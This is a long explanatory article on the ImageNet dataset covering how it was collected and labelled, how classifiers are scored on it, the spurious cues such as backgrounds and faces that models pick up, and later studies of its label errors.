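# ImageNet: the dataset, its use as a benchmark and pretraining source, and the spurious features found in it

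## ImageNet, image classifiers and how they are tested

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs from the web, sorted by English noun concepts from WordNet, a dictionary for computers that groups words by meaning. It became the standard dataset for training and testing programs that recognise objects in pictures. Each WordNet entry, or synset, consists of a concept and the words that name it. Entries are grouped under broader ones, so husky is under working dog, then dog, and eventually mammal. Six researchers at Princeton University first described the collection in *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009). They planned to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 images each, and their first release covered 5,247 synsets with 3.2 million images. By August 2014 the collection had grown to 21,841 synsets and 14,197,122 images, according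 to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

On the ImageNet website, the founders say they started the project because computer vision needed a hard shared problem with clear scoring rules, and because learning methods needed far more data than anyone had. So the same photographs served as both test and training material from the start.

The name ImageNet can refer to either of two datasets. ImageNet-21k is the large release with all 21,841 classes (some papers round this up to 22K). ImageNet-1k is a subset of 1,000 classes that the organisers chose for a yearly competition, which began in 2010. The list of classes has stayed the same since 2012. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. It is the most heavily used part of the collection, according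 to ImageNet's *Download* page, and in papers "accuracy on ImageNet" nearly always refers to this subset.

ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k differ more in how their classes relate to each other than in size. In ImageNet-1k no class is a broader or narrower version of another, although many are closely related, including 120 breeds of dog. ImageNet-21k has classes at every level of WordNet, but each image carries only one label. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) point out in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* that a picture of a chair may therefore be labelled "chair" or "furniture", and they show two photographs of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal". A model that answers "cow" for the second photograph would be marked wrong even though its answer is correct. ImageNet-21k also has no official division into training and test images, and some of its classes hold fewer than a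 dozen pictures. Researchers therefore use it mainly to train models and use ImageNet-1k to score them. In an update to its website, ImageNet (2021) removed 2,702 synsets for kinds of people from the full release because they might cause harmful behaviour in models. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k did not change.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes an image's pixels and returns one score per class. In a small example from the 2025 slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 × 3, for red, green and blue), which the function turns into 10 scores. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, takes 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, has 60 million weights and returns 1,000 scores.

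Between the input image and the scores, the network computes in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function, which in AlexNet replaces negative values with zero. The output of the last hidden layer, the one before the scores, is the feature vector. In AlexNet it is 4,096 numbers long (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Training determines what each number responds to, without anyone choosing it in advance. A single number may end up high for fur, a curved edge, green, or some mixture that has no name.

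The final layer turns the feature vector into scores. Write h for the feature vector. Each class k has its own list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and its score, called a logit, is

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

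pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, and a class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, the standard ImageNet-1k classifier cannot output "none of these". Given a picture of an empty meadow, it will still divide all the probability among its 1,000 classes.

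Take an invented classifier with only six classes, and a photograph of an ox in a field whose correct label is "ox". Suppose the last layer produces these logits:

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| water buffalo | 4 | 54.60 | 0.634 |
| ox | 3 | 20.09 | 0.233 |
| ram | 2 | 7.39 | 0.086 |
| hay | 1 | 2.72 | 0.032 |
| worm fence | 0 | 1.00 | 0.012 |
| barn | −1 | 0.37 | 0.004 |

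Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct only if the most probable class matches the label, so this one is an error. Top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if the label is anywhere among the five most probable classes, so here the answer passes. Had the label been "barn", it would have failed on both counts. Over four photographs whose correct labels came first, second, fourth and sixth, top-1 accuracy would be 25% and top-5 accuracy 75%. (With 1,000 classes, blind guessing gets 0.1% and 0.5%.)

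Top-5 accuracy is useful because each photograph in ImageNet-1k has only one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture of a strawberry and an apple that is labelled "strawberry". An algorithm cannot tell which fruit the label refers to, but five guesses cover most such cases. Top-1 and top-5 results can differ widely. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that AlexNet's error rates (100% minus accuracy) on the 2010 test images were 37.5% for top-1 and 17.0% for top-5.

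Training begins with random weights. The network processes a batch of labelled photographs, and a formula measures its error on each one. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. For the ox, that is −ln 0.233, or about 1.46; if the network had given "ox" a probability of 0.9, it would have been about 0.11. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and each weight is adjusted slightly to reduce it. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training images many times over five or six days.

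For the final layer the size of that step has a simple form. The weights of class k change in proportion to

(yₖ − pₖ) h

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. After the ox photograph, the weights for "ox" move by +0.77 times the feature vector and those for "water buffalo" by −0.63 times the same vector. The whole feature vector enters the sum. If one of its numbers is high because of the horns and another because of the grass, both now count for more towards "ox". Over the full training set, much of this cancels out. If grass were equally common in the pictures of every class, steps in one direction would roughly balance steps in the other. Where grass turns up more often with some classes than with others, a part remains, and the model has a cue: a property of the image that helps to predict the label. Nothing in the formula separates cues that belong to the animal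 from cues that belong to the field.

### Kinds of model

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN slides the same small filters over every part of the image, and each layer combines neighbouring results from the layer before, so the network builds up its answer from small regions. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, later became a common reference model.

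The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts each picture into square patches and processes them with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as if the patches were words in a sentence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer onwards. A CNN's design assumes that nearby pixels belong together, but a vision transformer has to learn most of that from data, so it does worse when data is limited. When trained on ImageNet-1k alone without strong safeguards against memorising, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. They matched or beat the ResNets only after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

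OpenAI's CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They trained two networks together, one to turn images into vectors and the other to do the same for text. In a batch of N pairs, training pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and pushes it away from those of the other N − 1 texts. To classify a photograph, one writes the name of each class as text and picks the text whose vector is closest to the photograph's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. However, the 500,000 search terms used to gather CLIP's data included every synset in WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its classes.

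Most practical uses of ImageNet involve two rounds of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns from a large dataset. In the second, called fine-tuning, an engineer replaces the final layer with one that has an output for each class in the new task, then continues training on a new and usually much smaller dataset. The feature vector carries over from pretraining to fine-tuning, along with whatever cues it responds to. Vision transformers and CLIP have their own large training sets, but in 2021 Ridnik and colleagues still described ImageNet-1k as the main dataset for pretraining in computer vision.

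### Training, validation and test images

A model with 60 million weights can memorise much of its training set, so its accuracy on those images is a poor measure of how well it classifies new ones. Researchers therefore keep two other sets of images out of training. They use the validation set to make choices that training doesn't, such as the number of layers or the size of the steps. The AlexNet team, for instance, used one to pick four constants in a formula that rescales the outputs of certain layers. The test set is for the final score, and ideally nobody uses it before then. The ImageNet-1k organisers have withheld the test labels in every competition after the first, so most papers, including the one by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead.

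These measures guard against memorising, but do much less against a cue that runs through the whole collection. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the training images came from the existing ImageNet, and the organisers gathered more photographs by the same method and split them at random into validation and test images. If most photographs of oxen on the web show grass, most oxen in all three sets will be standing on grass.

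Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy version of the problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training images the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. On new images with the same arrangement the network did very well. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned where the object was and not what it looked like. At least three rules fit the original images: go by the shape, go by the position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit any test set with the same arrangement, so a high score there cannot tell which one the network follows. (A CNN could not have learned this particular rule, the team notes. Its design rules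 it out.)

The same reasoning holds in a weaker form for real photographs, which are less tidy than stars and moons. If two rules give different answers on 3% of the test images, their accuracies on those images can differ by at most three percentage points. For example, one rule might recognize an ox by its horns and hide, while another answers "ox" whenever there is a meadow. If the two rules nearly always agree on a collection of images, they will get nearly the same score, and a bigger test set from the same collection will only measure the small gap more precisely. Telling them apart requires pictures on which they disagree, such as an ox on a beach or an empty meadow.

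Such pictures are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the kind of images a model is trained on and the kind it is later used on. Shifts also happen unintentionally. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases by a metal marker visible on the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

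In 2011 the organisers of the ImageNet competition added a task in which an algorithm had to name an object and draw a box around it, to test whether it had learned the look of the object "rather than its image context". The box had to overlap well with one that a person drew. This is a stricter test than naming alone, but a model can locate an ox correctly and still rely partly on the grass to name it. Accuracy, with or without boxes, records whether the model's answer matched the label. Other experiments are needed to find out what in the photograph the model used to label it correctly.

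## How the images were collected and labelled

The ImageNet team took its concepts from WordNet, downloaded candidate pictures for each concept from the web, and paid people to pick out the correct ones (Deng et al., 2009). Whether grass becomes a cue for "ox" depends on which photographs of oxen the team found and kept.

### From dictionary entries to candidate images

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling WordNet by hand in 1985, as Yang, Qinami and colleagues recount in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). Each synset has a short definition, called the gloss. Starting from synsets instead of single words removed one source of error, because WordNet has separate entries for "bank" meaning the side of a river and "bank" meaning a financial institution.

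WordNet also supplied much finer classes than people use when they name things unprompted. Deng and colleagues compared ImageNet with labels from the ESP game, in which two online players see the same picture and try to type the same word. Players mostly agree on everyday words such as "bird" and rarely on more specific ones such as "sparrow". ImageNet's pictures were spread far more evenly across general and specific levels.

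The first release covered 12 branches of the hierarchy: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. Mammals accounted for 1,170 of the 5,247 synsets and about 862,000 of the 3.2 million images. More than half of all synsets had over 500 images, but about a fifth had very few. Some of these, such as "vespertilian bat", had few images available on the web, and others, such as "two-year-old horse", are hard to illustrate.

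To find candidates, the team sent each synset's synonyms to several search engines, listed in a 2009 ImageNet poster as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Search engines at the time could barely analyse the pictures themselves and mostly matched captions and tags, so many results were irrelevant. Deng and colleagues, citing an earlier study, put the accuracy of image search at about 10%. That figure may be too low for some classes. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), researchers repeated the search on Flickr for 100 ImageNet classes, collected 1.45 million candidates, and judged 10% to 50% of the labels correct, depending on the class.

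At 10% accuracy, the team needed 5,000 to 10,000 candidates to get 500 to 1,000 good images for a synset, but a search engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand per query. To find more, they added a word from the next broader synset to the search term if that word also appeared in the synset's definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the WordNets in those languages. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average.

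The translations were meant to make the pictures more varied as well as more numerous, but Yang and colleagues cite two studies which found that most of the images in ImageNet-1k still came from Europe and the United States.

### Ten thousand candidates and a vote

Sorting the candidate images took the most work. *Where have we been?*, the slides of a 2017 talk by Fei-Fei and Deng, describes two plans that failed before one worked. The first was to hire undergraduates. With 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidates for each, three people checking each image and a rate of two images per second, the job would have taken 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. The second was to let an algorithm do some of the sorting. The founders objected that a dataset made by machines can only match the best algorithms of its day, and they wanted a dataset that would help improve algorithms. The third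 plan was to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

A worker saw the definition of one synset, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and clicked on every image that contained the object. To keep the collection diverse, Deng and colleagues encouraged workers to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden, there were several objects, or the scene was cluttered. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) recreated the task with grids of 48 images.

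Workers make mistakes, and they also disagree honestly, especially about narrow concepts. In an example in the 2009 paper, six workers judged whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one picture, but they split three to three on another and four to two on the last. A fixed number of votes per image would have been too many for "cat" and too few for "Burmese cat", so the team let the number vary.

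For each synset, they first drew a random sample of candidates and had at least 10 workers vote on each. From those votes they built a table for that synset, which gives the probability that an image is good after a particular combination of yes and no votes. The paper has no formula for this step. The natural reading is that the full set of votes on a sampled image stood in for the truth, and the team counted how often the first one, two or three votes had pointed the right way. Each remaining candidate then went to one worker after another until its probability reached a threshold set in advance. These are the values Deng and colleagues published for two synsets:

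| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| one yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| two yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| three yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| two yes, one no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| one yes, one no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| one no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| two no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The paper does not give the confidence threshold for accepting an image, so this example uses 0.90 for illustration. After one yes vote, a candidate image for "cat" has a confidence of 0.85, which is below the threshold. A second yes raises it to 0.97, and the image enters the dataset. A candidate for "Burmese cat" reaches only 0.83 after two yes votes and exactly 0.90 after three. If the second worker votes no instead, both candidates drop to roughly even odds, and a yes from the third worker only returns them to about where they were after one vote.

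The columns differ because a yes vote is stronger evidence for "cat" than for "Burmese cat". The second yes raises the odds that the image is good from about 6:1 to about 32:1 for "cat", but only from about 2:1 to about 5:1 for "Burmese cat", because many people who vote yes can't tell a Burmese cat from another brown cat.

The 2009 poster also has a measure of disagreement for single images. If f is the share of yes votes, the score is

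d = −(f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f))

The score d is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. An image with eight yes votes out of ten scores 0.72, and one with three out of ten scores 0.88. The average d over a synset's images was low for concepts about as specific as everyday words, such as "bear", and higher for narrower ones, such as "Welsh pony". For some synsets, no image won a majority, and the team took this as a sign that the concept is hard to illustrate with pictures.

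### What the two quality checks measured

Deng and colleagues tested the dataset for accuracy and diversity. To measure accuracy, they drew 80 synsets at random from different depths of the mammal and vehicle branches and asked a separate group of people to verify every image in them. On average, 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images from the competition by hand and found five errors, also an accuracy of 99.7%.

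That figure is higher than any probability in the table above. Either the real threshold was very strict or the checkers were more lenient than the voters, and the second possibility is hard to rule out, since someone who is shown a brown cat under the heading "Burmese cat" may well agree. The 2009 check also left out ten of the twelve branches. (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, from 2024, is one of several later studies of errors in the labels.)

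The checkers judged only whether the named object was in the picture, so even a perfect result would not have ruled out spurious cues. A folder of 1,000 ox images, all showing the animal on grass, would score 100%. The checkers also saw only accepted images, so they could not tell which correct images the voters had rejected.

To test diversity, the team averaged each synset's images pixel by pixel, shrank the result to 32 by 32 pixels and saved it as a lossless JPEG. A smaller file indicates more variety, because varied images average to something close to a plain grey blur, while an object that always appears in the same place and pose keeps its outline. For elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses, ImageNet's averages gave smaller files than those of Caltech101, an older dataset with 101 classes. ImageNet's files were about the same size as those of Caltech256, whose makers had designed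 it to be more varied.

This test picks up variation in position, pose and viewpoint, but it would miss a shared type of background, such as a meadow. Images of a thousand oxen in a thousand different fields average out to a smooth green patch, which compresses about as well as a smooth grey one. The test is also applied to one synset at a time, so it can't identify cues, which are differences between classes.

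*Places* (2016), a paper on a dataset of scenes, later compared the diversity of three datasets using human judgements instead of file sizes. Workers looked at pairs of images from the datasets and chose the most similar pair. Across 88 scene categories, the diversity scores were 0.83 for Places, 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.50 for SUN, another scene dataset. Three equally diverse datasets would each have scored about 0.67. The comparison covered only scenes, while most of ImageNet consists of objects.

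### How cues got in

Search engines favour typical pictures. Most images in the synset "beekeeper" show people with bees, and most in "mother" show women with children. Yang and colleagues point out that a beekeeper away from the hive is still a beekeeper, but a search for the word will rarely return such a photograph, and workers would struggle to confirm the label if it did. Because of the same tendency, the competition organisers had to write separate queries, such as "African safari" and "kitchenette", when they needed cluttered scenes with several objects for a new task in 2013.

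An extreme case is the synset "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, long before photography. The search engines returned pictures of ancient artefacts, some with no person in them, and the workers accepted these. Yang and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on 143 synsets for kinds of people. It correctly classified 55.9% of test images overall and 89% of those for "ancient", apparently because their colours and unusual objects set them apart.

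The workers could not correct for this, because they were asked only to confirm one proposed label, without knowing the other classes, and had to ignore everything else in the picture. If the label was "hummingbird" and the photo showed one at a feeder, the correct answer was yes, and nobody recorded the feeder. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked new workers the same kind of question about 10,000 validation images, but tested several plausible labels for each image, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When they saw the candidate labels side by side and had to choose, they picked far fewer, so much of the confusion came from the form of the question.

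In doubtful cases, the search query decided the label. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and if a search returned a picture of the wrong one, most workers would have accepted it. Pictures with several objects could also get their label from the query. Tsipras and colleagues found that photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform people consider the main object, although "military uniform" is a separate class. Models still tend to predict "pickelhaube" for these photographs. The researchers think models have probably learned from the dataset that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while the helmets are uncommon in pictures labelled "military uniform".

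Voting also narrowed the range of pictures, because it removed difficult images as well as wrong ones. An image entered the dataset only if several strangers quickly agreed that it showed its class, which favoured clear and familiar views. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, images that received all 36 votes plainly show their class, while some of those that received none look mislabelled.

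Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tried to measure the effect of the visual check by building a version of ImageNet without one. They selected 822,000 images by caption alone from LAION, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and covered 915 of the 1,000 classes. They then used the vectors that CLIP assigns to images to compare how similar the images within each class were. In almost two thirds of the classes, the version selected by caption was clearly more varied. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, while CLIP scored about the same on both.

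LAION and the sources of ImageNet differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the voting caused the uniformity. Better evidence comes from ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the test set in three versions. On average, 73% of the workers who saw an image in the loosest version had accepted it, compared with 93% in the strictest. The stricter the version, the more alike its images were and the more they resembled the original ImageNet. Since the versions differ mainly in how much agreement they required, this links the uniformity to people's judgements of the pictures. It does not show what the images have in common, because two pictures with similar CLIP vectors might share a pose, a background or lighting.

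The team searched and voted one synset at a time, with no step to compare classes. They did not check that oxen and water buffaloes appeared against the same backgrounds, or that people appeared as often beside guitars as beside birds. Russakovsky and colleagues measured the boxes that people had drawn around the objects and found that the object takes up 35.8% of the picture in the average class, which leaves almost two thirds of the picture where such differences could appear.

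Human faces are one cue that researchers have counted across the whole of ImageNet-1k. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found at least one face in 17% of the images, but the share varies enormously between groups of classes:

| Group of classes | Images with a face |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 35.3% |
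| Insects | 1.8% |
| Birds | 1.7% |

Suppose a model must classify a picture as either a clothing class or a bird class, and both are equally likely beforehand. A detected face by itself moves the odds to about 35 to 1 in favour of clothing (58.9 divided by 1.69). This cue arose unintentionally, because people wear clothes and seldom pose with wild birds. Grass, water, snow and kitchen counters could be informative in the same way, but the team kept no record of them.

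### Choosing the 1,000 classes

For the first competition in 2010, the organisers chose the classes by drawing synsets at random from those then in ImageNet and removing the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of the classes, because the new task of drawing a box around the object made no sense for a class such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether algorithms could make fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Of the classes used in 2014, 639 had been in every competition.

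The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the motive for the exact choice of classes "not entirely clear". Since the list began as a random draw, there may be little more to explain, except for the dog classes. With 50 validation images per class, dogs make up 6,000 of the 50,000 images used to calculate most published accuracies.

The size of the three sets also changed over the first years:

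| Year | Training images | Per class | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 668–3,047 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 384–1,300 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 2012–2014 | 1,281,167 | 732–1,300 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The number of images per class varies only in the training set. Every class has exactly 50 validation images and, from 2011, 100 test images. The organisers did not balance what surrounds the objects in these two sets, which are used for scoring.

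### Labels for people, and people's faces

ImageNet-1k has only three classes for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full collection had 2,832 such classes, with about 8.3% of its images. WordNet is a record of English and includes slurs. In 2009 the team dropped every synset whose gloss contained a word such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but many offensive labels had no such warning in their glosses.

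The team disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019 while it reviewed these labels. Twelve graduate students went through all 2,832 and marked 1,593 as unsafe, which together covered 600,040 images. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of the unsafe labels were offensive in any context and 1,155 were sensitive, meaning they could offend depending on how someone applied them. The sensitive labels included those for religion and sexual orientation. The team announced its findings in September 2019. Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, whose online art project ImageNet Roulette had drawn attention to problems in training data, responded that the project had achieved its aims and that they would take it down.

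Some harmless labels, such as "philanthropist", describe nothing that a photograph can show. Others get unrepresentative pictures. Most images in the synset "Bahamian" show traditional costumes that people in the Bahamas wear only on special occasions, because search engines returned those pictures and workers could agree on them. Yang and colleagues therefore asked workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily they could picture each of the 1,239 remaining concepts. Only 158 scored 4 or more, and the researchers advised against training models on the others. The ratings are an imperfect guide, since "daughter" scored 5.0 even though a photograph cannot show that a woman is somebody's daughter. Workers probably found the concept easy to picture because many of them know one. In 2021 the team finally deleted 2,702 of the original 2,832 synsets, leaving 130.

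Blurring faces changed the images in ImageNet-1k, whereas deleting labels did not. To find the faces, the team ran Amazon's face detector over all 1.43 million images and had Mechanical Turk workers correct the results, identifying 562,626 faces in 243,198 images. The corrected results still missed about one face per 50 images in 20 classes chosen because the detector was likely to struggle with them, such as gorillas and basketballs. In March 2021, ImageNet's creators told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the original images with the blurred ones.

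To measure the effect of blurring faces, Yang, Yau and colleagues trained 15 networks, three times each, on the original images and again on the blurred ones, and tested each on images of the same kind. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, from 70.0%, and top-5 accuracy by 0.4 points, from 89.1%. Covering the faces with a grey rectangle lowered accuracy slightly more, by 0.9 and 0.7 points respectively.

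The losses were much larger for objects that people wear on their faces or hold up to them. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.7 points for "mask" and by 8.9 for "harmonica", where the blur often hid part of the object. Top-1 accuracy also fell by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 for "Siberian husky", although few pictures in either class contain a person. Top-5 accuracy barely changed for either breed. The two look so alike that the networks' choice between them is almost arbitrary, and the retrained networks predicted "Siberian husky" more often.

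The experiment shows how well a network can do without clear faces. These networks had trained on blurred pictures, so they could learn to rely on whatever remained, including hands, bodies, clothes and the blurred patch itself. The small average loss therefore doesn't show that ordinary ImageNet models ignore faces. Measuring how much those models rely on faces would require training a network on the original images and blurring the faces only in the test images.

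## What an ImageNet accuracy score measures

An ImageNet accuracy score measures how often a model's answer matches the one label attached to each photograph in one collection. Researchers usually read it more broadly, as a measure of how well the model recognises objects. That reading would be accurate if every label were the only right answer, if photographs from elsewhere were about as hard to classify, and if a model could reach the label only by recognising the object.

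### The yearly challenge

The score got its standing from the competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained on the same images and sent in answers for test images. The organisers at first ranked entries by top-1 error, by top-5 error and by a third measure, which punished confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, all three produced the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used top-5 error alone. These are the winners among teams that trained only on the official data:

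| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |

In 2012 the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, and the third and fourth teams were less than a point behind. AlexNet's error was almost ten points lower than the runner-up's. With 100,000 test images, chance could have changed AlexNet's error by only about 0.4 points either way. The next year 24 teams took part, more than in the first three years combined, and most of them used CNNs. Fei-Fei and Deng reported in the competition's closing talk that the winning error had fallen to about 3% by 2016. They then handed the competition over to Kaggle, a website for data science contests.

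One of the organisers' own analyses already hinted that models used more than the object. For each class they took the best result that any team had achieved, and then grouped the classes by the size of the object in real life. For very large things, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, the best entries named 96.4% correctly but also drew an acceptable box around only 73.4%. For large things such as killer whales and lions, the figures were 97.0% and 82.4%. The organisers concluded that very large objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help a model to name them but not to locate them. (It may also just be harder to say where a mosque ends.)

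### Where the human figure comes from

People often compare these results with a human error rate of about 5%, which comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a member of the organising team. The task is very hard without practice because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind. The organisers therefore built a web page that showed a test image next to the full list of classes, with 13 example photographs for each class, and asked two practised annotators to pick five classes per image.

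| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right class was on the list. The human error rate therefore depends heavily on practice with ImageNet's classes, and more practice might have brought it below 5.1%.

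People and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. Fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused no human errors in the sample. A model can therefore beat the human score by distinguishing similar classes well and still miss objects that a person would see.

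### Photographs with several right answers

Top-1 accuracy, now the usual figure, allows a model one guess instead of five, so a model can be marked wrong for correctly naming an object in a photograph that shows several. Tsipras and colleagues had people identify every object in 10,000 validation images and found that 2,156 of them contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Top-1 accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on these images than on the rest. The gap almost vanished when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the image, so most of it was due to the scoring rather than to models failing to recognize objects.

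In the same year Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. They collected possible labels from 19 models and had five experts label 256 images as a reference. The smallest useful group they found had six models, whose suggestions covered 97% of the experts' labels. They kept the original label where all six models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged each suggested label with "yes", "no" or "maybe", seeing up to eight labels side by side. A statistical model then combined the votes, giving less weight to unreliable raters.

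The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they ended up with no label. A model's answer counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any of the image's labels.

The original ImageNet labels score 90.02% on this test when they are graded as if they were a model's answers. Two models of the time scored slightly higher, BiT-L with 90.54% and Noisy Student with 90.55%. BiT-L had an advantage because it was one of the six models used to suggest labels, but Noisy Student scored about the same without being one of them.

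Some of the progress on the original labels came from models learning which of several correct labels the dataset tends to have. To show this, Beyer and colleagues compared real models with a hypothetical one that picks at random from the correct labels for each photograph. If the choice among the correct labels were arbitrary, no model could do better on average. For the class "desktop computer", the hypothetical model would match the original label 29.9% of the time, because more than three quarters of the photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which have their own classes. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. The best models beat the hypothetical one across most of the 253 classes in which such overlaps are common.

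Models apparently match the labels on these images partly because they have learned which objects tend to be labeled in ImageNet, as with the pickelhaube. The labels and the models may also both usually favor the most prominent object, but that probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects that Tsipras and colleagues studied, most people chose a different main object from the one in the label, yet models still matched the label much more often than a random choice among the objects would have. Learning which objects tend to be labeled improves accuracy on ImageNet's test images, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what is in a picture.

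In other cases, the correct label cannot be determined from the image. ImageNet-1k has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "missile" and "projectile, missile". Tsipras and colleagues found several pairs of classes that no model could tell apart better than chance.

### Wrong labels

Some ImageNet labels are plainly wrong. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives the examples of a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile". Estimates of the number of wrong labels have risen as researchers have looked harder for them.

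Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to choose which validation images to check. The algorithm used a model's predictions to estimate how often images of one class carry the label of another, and flagged images whose labels had the lowest predicted probability relative to the best alternative. Five workers then reviewed each of the 5,440 flagged images. For 2,916 of them, or 5.83% of the validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. This count is a minimum, because nobody checked the other 44,560 images.

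Correcting these labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues compared. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger models predicted the wrong label more often than smaller models did, and the corrected label less often. The wrong labels follow patterns, and a model with more capacity learns more of them. The researchers calculated that the small ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

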